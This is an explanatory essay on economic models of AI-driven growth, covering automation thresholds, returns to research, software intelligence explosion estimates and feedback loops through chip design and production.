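X₁ is the quantity of the first task, X₂ is the quantity of the second, and the exponents add up to 1. People do a task until someone invents a machine for it, and from then on one unit of capital does what one unit of labour did. If we group the tasks by whether people or machines do them, the equation becomes the familiar Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), apart from a constant. The capital share, α, is the sum of the exponents on the tasks that machines do.

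If AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks that people still do, capital's exponent rises from α to α + f × (1 − α), and labour's falls from 1 − α to (1 − f) × (1 − α). With α at 0.4, automating half of the human tasks raises capital's exponent from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers labour's from 0.6 to 0.3. BBVA OpenMind, a publishing project of the Spanish bank BBVA, attributes the resulting growth to replacing labour, which is in finite supply, with capital, which is not.

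This version of the model assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, so when a task becomes cheaper, people buy proportionally more of it and its share of total spending stays the same. If σ is below 1, the tasks that still need human workers become bottlenecks, and growth accelerates less readily than in the calculations below.

Zeira's model fits the past century poorly. In the model, continued automation should raise both the capital share and the growth rate. Automation has continued since the industrial revolution, but Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the 20th century. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that the economy keeps creating new tasks for people while machines take over old ones. In their review of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023),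 Trammell and Korinek accept that explanation for the past but doubt it would hold indefinitely. People have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do the new tasks.

### How much automation is enough

Research consists of tasks too. Suppose that a single research sector improves technology for the whole economy and that its only capital is the AI that has replaced researchers. Research effort is then

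R = K^f_R × L^(1−f_R)

where f_R is the automated share in research and f_P, below, is the automated share in production. Suppose also that the number of people is fixed.

As in the earlier derivation, a 1% rise in output eventually raises capital by 1%. In production, the extra capital adds α + f_P × (1 − α) percent to output. In research it raises effort by f_R percent, and so output by r × f_R percent in the long run. Growth accelerates if the two gains add up to more than 1%:

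α + f_P × (1 − α) + f_R × r > 1

Subtracting α from both sides and dividing by 1 − α gives

f_P + f_R × r / (1 − α) > 1

This is the σ = 1 result of Aghion, Jones and Jones, rearranged to give each sector its own term. It can also be written as f_R × r > (1 − α) × (1 − f_P), which means that AI's contribution through research must exceed the exponent that human labour still has in production.

With r at 0.32 and α at 0.4, the weight on research automation is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. Automating all of research is therefore not enough to reach the threshold. AI would also have to take over about 47% of production tasks. The table shows the long-run growth rate of output for other combinations, assuming the labour force grows by 1% a year.

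| Research tasks done by AI | Production tasks done by AI | f_P + 0.53 × f_R | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.53 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.77 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 30% | 0.83 | 4.2% |
| 66% | 66% | 1.01 | accelerates |
| 100% | 50% | 1.03 | accelerates |

Growth in the first row is below actual American growth because the calculation assumes that the number of researchers grows only as fast as the labour force. The second row is the earlier example with a sum of 0.72, in which output could buy research effort but not production workers. Automating all research in that economy roughly doubles growth in income per person, from 0.5% to 1.1% a year.

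Just above the threshold, growth accelerates so slowly that it would not come near 30% within a human lifetime. With all of research and half of production automated, λ = 1 and initial growth of 3%, output in the equation would become infinite after about 1,700 years, compared with 138 years if AI did everything.

The result also depends on r. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. If so, part of the apparent fall in research productivity comes from less able researchers rather than harder problems. Ekerdt and Wu correct for this and put r at about 0.6. That figure may suit AI better, because a laboratory can run many copies of its best system instead of hiring ever less able people. With r at 0.6 and α at 0.4, the weight on research is 1, and full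 automation of research alone would put the economy exactly on the threshold. With α at 0.3, the weight would be 0.86, again below the threshold.

All of these figures are based on treating research as one activity. Davidson and colleagues extend the condition to several research sectors that speed one another up, and this feedback can make the condition easier to meet.

### Machines that build machines

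If AI takes over production completely but technology stands still, growth becomes faster without accelerating. Labour drops out of the production function, which becomes Y = A × K, and the growth rate is

growth rate of Y = s × A − δ

where s is again the investment rate and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5, s is 20% and δ is 5%, the economy grows by 5% a year. If A is 1, it grows by 15%.

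Returns to capital no longer diminish, because the machines don't have to share a fixed workforce. Growth is therefore exponential, at a rate that depends on how many resources machines need to build more machines.

Human researchers could still improve the machines. If they raised A by 1.5% a year, the growth rate of the economy in the example would rise from 5% to 15% in about 47 years and keep rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth is super-exponential but not hyperbolic.

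If output can buy every other input, growth becomes hyperbolic as soon as AI does any of the research, because the exponents then sum to more than 1. Natural resources may not meet that condition. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income at less than 5%. If resources had an exponent of 0.05, AI would have to do about 16% of research tasks to push the sum above 1.

People might respond to rapid growth by saving less. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving cannot fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating when technology keeps improving. The return on an extra machine rises with the level of technology, A, so people who consume now give up more and more future consumption.

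### Automating production or automating research

Trammell and Korinek think automating production is the more reliable route to much faster growth. They think automating research alone is more likely to have only a moderate long-run effect, but also more likely to cause a faster growth explosion than automating production alone could.

Their benchmark for research is stricter than the σ = 1 condition. They assume that workers remain a bottleneck in production, so extra machines there add almost nothing and output rises only with technology and the workforce. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 1, compared with 0.6 when σ is 1 and α is 0.4. An r of one-third is too low in either case. In their model, automating research would raise the growth rate of technology from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate.

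The transition could be much more dramatic than this long-run result. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined computing power of these chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2% of American GDP, so it has room to grow. With r at 0.32, a permanent tenfold rise in research effort would eventually double the level of technology, which took about 40 years at the pace of the past century. How soon this would happen depends on λ.

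Such a surge would be temporary if research remained the only automated sector. But it could have permanent effects, because the virtual researchers could work on machines that replace labour in production. In the σ = 1 model, such machines would raise f_P towards the 47% required for acceleration.

In some growth models, progress is limited by firms' incentive to invest in research rather than by a shortage of researchers. These models build on Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which an innovator profits only until someone else produces a better version. Faster progress shortens that period, so firms stop investing in research once they expect rivals to overtake them too soon. Trammell and Korinek observe that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research and still don't produce explosive growth. In one version, from an appendix by Aghion, Jones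 and Jones, partly automating research even slows growth. This is a serious objection to the idea that automating research would lead to explosive growth, but it gives no reason for machines that replace production workers to multiply more slowly.

### AI as a workforce that output can buy

Davidson asks what would happen if a company announced robots that could do any job for less than a human worker. Total labour would then be the sum of human and AI labour, and people could invest part of output in more AI labour. This would restore the feedback that he believes accelerated growth before 1880, except that extra output would produce more AI workers instead of more children.

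He reaches the same conclusion by treating AI as capital. Extra laptops stop raising output once nobody is left to use them, but an AI system could replace both the laptop and its user.

AI workers would also have advantages that extra people lack. As Erdil and Besiroglu point out, every human worker must learn from scratch, whereas a developer can train an AI system once and spread the cost over all the copies. The developer can also copy only the systems that perform best. An AI worker needs no time off, so it could work about 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee. Once AI can do a job, the supply of labour for that job depends mainly on the price of computing power, plus the price of a robot if the work is physical, though these advantages don't establish that AI can do every job.

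### What an AI worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth. They deliberately leave out technical progress and assume constant returns to labour and capital, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3. The labour force consists of people and AI systems that can do any job, and people invest a fraction s of output in AI workers and other capital. Using an American capital stock of $70 trillion and a labour force of 165 million, they find that steady growth exceeds 30% a year if

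cost per AI worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000

The growth rate is 30% × s × (150,000/cost)^0.7, so halving the cost of an AI worker makes growth about 1.6 times as fast.

The cost estimate uses Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. At 2023 prices for the H100, then Nvidia's leading data-centre chip, this works out to about $15,000 per worker. With 20% of output saved, a rate in line with the history of Western countries, the calculated growth rate is almost exactly at the 30% threshold.

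The inputs they list imply a slightly higher cost. A $30,000 chip with a peak speed of 4 × 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that, does the work of 1.6 brains. The hardware for one worker then costs about $19,000, and growth falls to 26%. The $30,000 energy bill they list for three years would double the cost if the investor had to pay it in advance.

Chips have become cheaper since 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years for the price of computing power, which would bring $19,000 down to about $8,200 by late 2026. Strong demand could keep actual prices above this projection, since their calculation leaves out the effect of demand on prices.

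Depreciation matters more than they allow for. They treat it as small compared with growth, but their price calculation assumes that a chip lasts three years, which means it loses about a third of its value each year. The last column of the table uses this rate for chips and 5% a year for other capital.

| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Growth without wear | Growth with wear |
|---|---|---|---|
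| Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, 2023 | $15,000 | 30% | 9% |
| Their listed inputs, 2023 | $19,000 | 26% | 5% |
| Price trend to late 2026 | $8,200 | 46% | 23% |
| Same, if the brain does 10^16 computations a second | $82,000 | 9% | none |

"None" means that the AI workforce could not replace itself fast enough to sustain growth on its own. Erdil and Besiroglu recognise both problems. If the higher estimate for the brain is right, they think explosive growth is unlikely at the prices they used. They also calculate that depreciation of 30% a year would double the required saving rate to 40%, which some East Asian economies have reached.

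The calculation includes the cost of a brain that is active all year, but an employer needs only about 2,000 hours of work to replace a full-time employee. Dividing the cost by 4.4 to account for this raises growth with wear in the second row from 5% to almost 50%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an advanced industrial robot at around $100,000, and adding one for each AI worker in the second row would cut growth without wear from 26% to 7%. They expect robots to become cheaper as production expands.

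Plausible inputs fall on both sides of the threshold, so the calculation cannot establish that growth would reach 30%. It does show that once AI can do every job, growth can be explosive without increasing returns or further technical progress, as long as AI hardware is cheap enough.

It is also unclear what the extra output would consist of. When a population doubles, the economy can supply the same kinds of goods and services to twice as many people. AI workers don't add consumers, so output per person would have to rise enormously, which Erdil and Besiroglu concede is harder without new technology. They answer that many people could become far richer without any inventions. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply GDP by orders of magnitude, if resources allowed it.

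Firms would start to replace workers long before AI was cheap enough for explosive growth. In a model that Trammell and Korinek present, a machine that can do all of a worker's job is worth building once capital per worker exceeds the machine's cost multiplied by α/(1 − α). The American figures above imply about $424,000 of capital per worker, so with α at 0.4, the machine would be worth building at any price up to about $640,000. That limit would be lower if the machine wore out faster than other equipment. At a price of $640,000, the formula from Erdil and Besiroglu gives growth of only about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek argue that because wages rise with technology, full automation would eventually become profitable even if the machines never got cheaper, as long as someone knew how to build them.

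### Davidson's probability

In June 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He combined a more than 30% chance that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time with a more than one-third chance that such AI then causes explosive growth. He drew on several forecasts for the 30% figure. In surveys, AI practitioners put the probability of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. A colleague's estimate based on computing power put the probability of human-level AI by 2080 at about 70%, while Davidson's own comparison with earlier technologies put it at about 15%.

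The second number is mostly judgement. Davidson thought there was a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question. Erdil and Besiroglu later put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against high confidence in their estimate.

Economists who forecast growth directly have been far more sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson found, every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey gave them 20th-century growth data and did not mention advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do all human work.

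Davidson also saw the absence of any sign of acceleration in economic data as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would arrive within about 20 years. Trammell and Korinek found no such sign in data up to 2025 either, but they consider this absence weaker evidence against a transition that begins in research. AI could then improve for some time inside laboratories before it much affected output elsewhere, and the usual economic statistics would give little warning.

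## Software improving software on a fixed stock of chips

If the transition begins inside AI laboratories, its first feedback loop may need little from the rest of the economy. AI systems that could do AI research would look for better algorithms, which would let the same chips do more AI research and lead to further improvements. This loop could run much faster than one that depends on investment, because nobody would have to build a factory or buy another chip. Researchers call it a software intelligence explosion if progress speeds up as the loop repeats. "Software" here covers training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and anything else that improves AI without more computing power.

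In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if another input limits the pace of improvement. Good's argument is a reason to expect each machine to be better at research than the one before. But the next improvement may also be harder to find, and progress slows if the difficulty grows faster than the machines' research ability.

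### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, research effort is proportional to A. The ideas production function becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^λ / A^β = k × A^(λ−β)

where k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as

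r > 1

With a fixed stock of chips, no physical input accumulates, so d is zero and the earlier threshold, r + d > 1, becomes r > 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. A larger stock of chips would shorten every doubling but would not change that ratio.

The table works through two cases. Research difficulty, β, is 1 in both, and the first doubling takes a year.

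| Doubling of software | Time with r = 1.2 | Time with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| First ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |
| All together | 7.7 years | no limit |

With r at 1.2, the extra research that follows a doubling of software would by itself make progress 2.3 times as fast. Each percentage improvement also takes twice as much work, so progress speeds up by 15%. Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. With r at 0.8, the extra research would by itself make progress only 1.74 times as fast, which is too little to offset the doubled work, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Software still improves a thousandfold in 20 years,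 but without an explosion.

The first case relies on a generous assumption about speed. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, then λ is 1.2, so twice as many AI researchers would more than double the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and all of them together take about 15 times as long as the first.

### Estimating r from past progress

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, so past data show how software improved as the number of researchers grew. Economists measure this improvement as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new program needs half as much computing power as an old one to reach the same performance. The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

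Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show how inaccurate this shortcut can be. Their best data cover the open-source chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They count a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, and measure research effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's developers run each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. When they fit the full equation with random shocks, they get an r of 0.825, with a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48.

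The two answers differ so much because the shortcut assumes that both series have settled into balanced growth. With the fitted values, a 23% annual rise in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish could improve faster than that for a time because it was still far below its long-run path. It also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

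The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to determine whether r is above or below 1. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a decade or two (four years for reinforcement learning) and a count of the people who published papers on the subject.

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
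| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and its doubling time rests on the least direct evidence of the four. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. Each row starts from a very broad assumption, centred on an r of 1, and updates it with a single observation. The ranges also assume that the equation is correct, and there is too little data to test that.

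When Erdil and colleagues applied their method to Bloom and colleagues' long series of productivity data for the whole US economy, they got an r of about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But research effort and productivity rose so closely together that they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The chess data do rule this out, although developers may have run more tests when the engine looked promising, and the method doesn't correct for this.

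A 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for r in AI software, after allowing for the limited computing power available for experiments. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites this range and puts the probability that the software loop could accelerate by itself at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

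### Researchers alone, or researchers and computing power

The estimates for computer vision count only researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. If the extra computing power caused some of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. The feedback loop on fixed chips would then be weaker than estimated, because AI could add researchers but not chips.

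The shortcut gives an r of 1.45 for computer vision if researchers are the only input. Now suppose researchers and computing power have equal weight in research effort, and computing power grew twice as fast as the number of researchers. Total effort then grew 1.5 times as fast as the number of researchers, so r is 0.97. On a fixed stock of chips, better software increases only the researchers' half of the effort, so the effective return is half of r, or 0.48. The same record of progress therefore puts the loop well above or well below the threshold, depending on how we measure effort.

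The estimate of r also depends on which researchers are counted. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, the number of people working on the exact problem usually grows much faster than the number in the wider discipline, since it starts from almost nothing. Counting only those people therefore gives a lower r than counting the whole discipline. It is often unclear which count is right, because ideas spread between neighbouring fields.

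Historical data cannot easily separate the effects of inputs that grew together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions behind the debate "shakier than most people realize" and regard experiments as the best way to improve them. For example, an experiment could give comparable research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

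The example also assumes that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments fairly easily. If they can't, the limit is tighter. In one calculation from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden (2025) make the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast the loop might run, using a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI. Their r is the return to AI labour alone, with computing power held fixed. They derive it from the estimate for computer vision by making five adjustments.

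| Adjustment | r afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Training efficiency in computer vision |
| More capable AI | 2.8 | Efficient training also allows better models, not just cheaper ones |
| Improvements after training | 4 | Fine-tuning, tools and better prompting add to progress |
| No growth in experiments | 3 | Growing computing power helped past research |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Larger computers used to open up new, easy improvements |
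| Easier ideas used up by 2030 | 1.2 | Returns fall as software approaches its limits |

Some of these steps are based on data. The reduction from 3 to 1.7, for example, reflects an OpenAI estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months, compared with 9 months in the estimate for computer vision. Others are closer to guesses. The doubling for more capable AI is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

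Of these guesses, the reduction for experiments matters most. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories cannot do many more of these experiments than before. But elsewhere in the model they give labour and computing power equal weight. If computing power for useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, equal weights would imply a cut of one half. The remaining steps would then give an r of about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and the loop would slow from the start.

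They allow for such errors by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is why they say initial acceleration will "probably (~60%)" occur.

### How fast and how far the loop could run

The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Its stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and it doesn't pause the work to check whether the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing four parameters at random each time.

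| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Parallel returns, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median λ of 0.3 is 0.6, which accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, multiplied by 0.5, the weight of labour relative to computing power. With these values, 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking faster involves no duplication, so a 30-fold gain in thinking speed would multiply the rate of progress by a further 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates equivalent to a speed-up of 10 when asked about the total, and 28 when asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier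 AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The room for improvement is the least certain parameter. The estimate assumes that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 computations to train, whereas a person's brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, give or take a factor of 100. The estimate adds another factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for improvements beyond the brain, such as better teaching material and far more of it. Gains this large would far exceed any on record. Epoch AI found a 100-fold gain in training efficiency over three years for one language model, but no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

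As software approaches the limit, r falls in equal steps with each doubling until it reaches zero. The results are:

| AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here means overall progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of it to software and half to computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, three years' worth of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings at their assumed rate of one every three months. They count three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

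Acceleration plays a small part in the typical case. With every parameter at its median, the model's equations give about 26 doublings in the first year, or a little over three years of overall progress. The pace peaks at about 17% above its starting level and then declines, because r drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings. A constant eightfold speed-up with no feedback would have given four years of progress. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the initial jump in speed. More extreme outcomes, with ten years of progress in one year, also need a high r and a distant limit.

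Two variants of the simulation lead to broadly similar conclusions. The first accounts for the need to train new models from scratch. As progress speeds up, companies have to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training, but this hardly changes the results. In the second, AI takes over research gradually, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 32%. The second variant also starts with a higher r of 1.7 and more room for improvement, because it begins at an earlier date.

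Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The model is probably too conservative in holding chips constant, because companies would keep buying more. On the other hand, it assumes that software gains will continue to improve AI's abilities as much as they have in recent years. Davidson and Houlden also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion could last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

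### The threshold as a reproduction number

In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for AI research. It compares how much a gain in capability helps later research with how much harder it makes the next gain. If the exponents are constant and every gain is fully passed on, this number equals λ/β, or r.

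Some gains are lost on the way to the next system because they fail a test, wait for human review or never reach the final product. Burtsev multiplies λ by the fraction that gets through. If r is 1.2 and 80% of each gain gets through, the reproduction number is 0.96, and the loop no longer amplifies itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive an equivalent threshold from elasticities. Their rough calibration for 2026 puts the present loop, in which people still do much of the research, below that threshold.

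Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement becomes part of a new system that can do research. A small initial gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however fast research proceeds. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows by at most 44% a year. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may therefore look like ordinary progress for some time, while rapid progress may come entirely from more chips and researchers.

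Laboratories also learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

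## Adding chip design, chip production and the wider economy

A software loop that is slightly too weak to accelerate on its own could still accelerate as part of a larger one. AI that can do software research may also be able to help design chips and do some of the work in the rest of the economy. Better chips and higher output would give AI laboratories more computing power to run more AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues model these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

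### How the loops combine

The model measures the AI workforce, Z, as a product:

Z = S × h × C

S is the quality of AI software, h is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, and C is the number of chips. Doubling any one of them doubles the amount of work AI can do. AI workers and people share the tasks in four sectors. Software research improves S, chip research improves h, and general research improves A, the technology of the whole economy. The fourth sector produces goods and services, and part of its output pays for more chips.

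Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1% for some outside reason, while the number of people stays the same. The table shows how much further growth this eventually causes through each sector, where f is the sector's automated share and r is its return to research.

| Sector | Effect of a larger AI workforce | Further growth of the AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | Every chip runs better software | f × r |
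| Chip research | Every chip does more calculations | f × r |
| General research | Output rises and pays for more chips | f × r / (1 − α) |
| Production | Output rises and pays for more chips | f |

Suppose AI does 20% of chip research. A 1% larger AI workforce then raises research effort by 0.2%. If the return to chip research is 5, each chip eventually does 0.2 × 5 = 1% more calculations, which makes the AI workforce another 1% larger. Strengths multiply along a loop because each step scales the gain from the step before. If any step has a strength of zero, the whole loop does too, so a high return to chip research adds nothing to the feedback until AI does some of that research.

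The loop through general research has an extra step, because better technology raises output and the higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. With a capital share of 0.4, technology that is 1% better eventually raises output by about 1.67%, which is 1/(1 − 0.4).

The loops' strengths add together because all four gains enlarge the same AI workforce. Suppose a 1% increase in that workforce leads to a further 0.6% through software research and 0.5% through production. Neither loop alone returns the
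 original 1%, but together they return 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

Simple addition works only because every loop here passes through the AI workforce. An earlier presentation of the model, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), handles other networks by arranging all the exponents in a matrix. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a single number that reflects every route through the network, is above 1.

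### The threshold in numbers

With estimates for each return and a capital share of 0.4, growth accelerates if

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chip research) + 0.53 × f(general research) + 1 × f(production) > 1

The last two terms are the σ = 1 condition for an economy with a single research sector, in which AI had to do all the research and about 47% of production. The 5 comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on chip density. It applies here, but not in the condition for the whole economy, because better chips enlarge the AI workforce proportionally. The software weight of 1 is a rounded compromise between 0.825 for the chess engine Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software.

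| Tasks done by AI | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13% in every sector | 0.98 | about at the threshold |
| 20% of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | at the threshold |
| All software research and 5% in every other sector | 1.33 | accelerates |

One task in chip research therefore counts as much as five tasks in production, or more than nine in general research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, 2026) write that a task in chip research counts "about ten times" as much as one in final goods, but the weights above imply five times.

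Automation would raise growth even below the threshold, slowly at first and then steeply. If the labour force grows by 1% a year and AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the equations give these long-run growth rates:

| Tasks done by AI in every sector | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 8% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 14% |

Growth doubles when AI takes over about 7% of tasks, close to the 8% that Davidson and colleagues report. An economy near the threshold would take a very long time to settle at its long-run growth rate, so the last row is not a forecast for the years just after AI takes over 12% of tasks.

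A threshold of 13% is hard to reconcile with the history of automation. Tractors took over much more than 13% of farm work, and growth did not explode. Davidson and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns were stronger in farming than they are in software and chips, or that some other bottleneck prevented an explosion. They also suggest that the automation of farming may have been part of the path to one. Another difference, under the condition, is that tractors replaced workers in production, where the weight is only 1, and did almost none of the research on better tractors. If AI did 13% of production and no research, the sum would be only 0.13.

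In the last case in the table of thresholds, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. In a simple simulation of the model, output then becomes infinite within six years.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, and software already improves quickly. According to figures they cite, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Fully automating software research would add effort to a field where progress is already fast.

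Davidson and colleagues say their result shows what is possible, and note that just above the threshold, output might take many decades to become infinite.

### What the low thresholds depend on

The estimate for chips contributes 5 of the 7.5 points of weight in the condition. It attributes all past progress to research effort that AI could take over, but chip companies also spend research money on equipment and materials. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, by Davidson and colleagues, also starts from a return of about 5 but lowers it to 3 by assuming that human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs. The table shows how lower values affect the network model when its other weights are unchanged.

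| Return to chip research | Threshold if AI does the same share everywhere | Threshold for chip research alone | Sum for all software research plus 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 28% | 100% | 1.13 |

Even a return of 1 leaves the uniform threshold below 30%. The six-year scenario hardly depends on chips, because software research alone brings the sum to 1. Its weak point is the return to software research. If that return is 0.825, the sum falls from 1.33 to 1.15. At 0.5, the low end of the range Eth and Davidson consider reasonable, the sum falls to 0.83 and growth does not accelerate.

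Both returns could also fall as the easiest ideas run out. Davidson and colleagues see no sign that the return to chip research has fallen over the history of Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. But that history doesn't cover research near the physical limits of present chip designs, which many engineers think are close.

The six-year figure is less reliable than the thresholds. Davidson and colleagues present it as a rough, illustrative calibration. It also depends on how much the economy invests, whereas the thresholds do not. Higher investment makes the stock of chips grow faster at first but does not change the strength of each loop.

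The model also leaves out the time needed to build factories and the extra cost of expanding quickly. Its output can become infinite in six years partly because money turns into working chips without delay. A real semiconductor factory takes years to build, so the feedback loops that pass through output could complete only a few cycles in six years.

The model also sets aside no computing power for experiments or for training new systems, and counts only people and AI workers as research effort. If researchers need more experiments to make use of better ideas, the true feedback loops are weaker than the modelled ones. Assuming that σ is 1 also makes the modelled loops stronger, although Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode at lower values if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. A variant of the model adds a fixed input, such as land, to allow for inputs that no amount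 of output can buy.

### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI progress into a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build and run the factories. It takes into account each loop's delay and how far each can improve before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
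|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | – | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | 75% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% | 90% | 10^5 |

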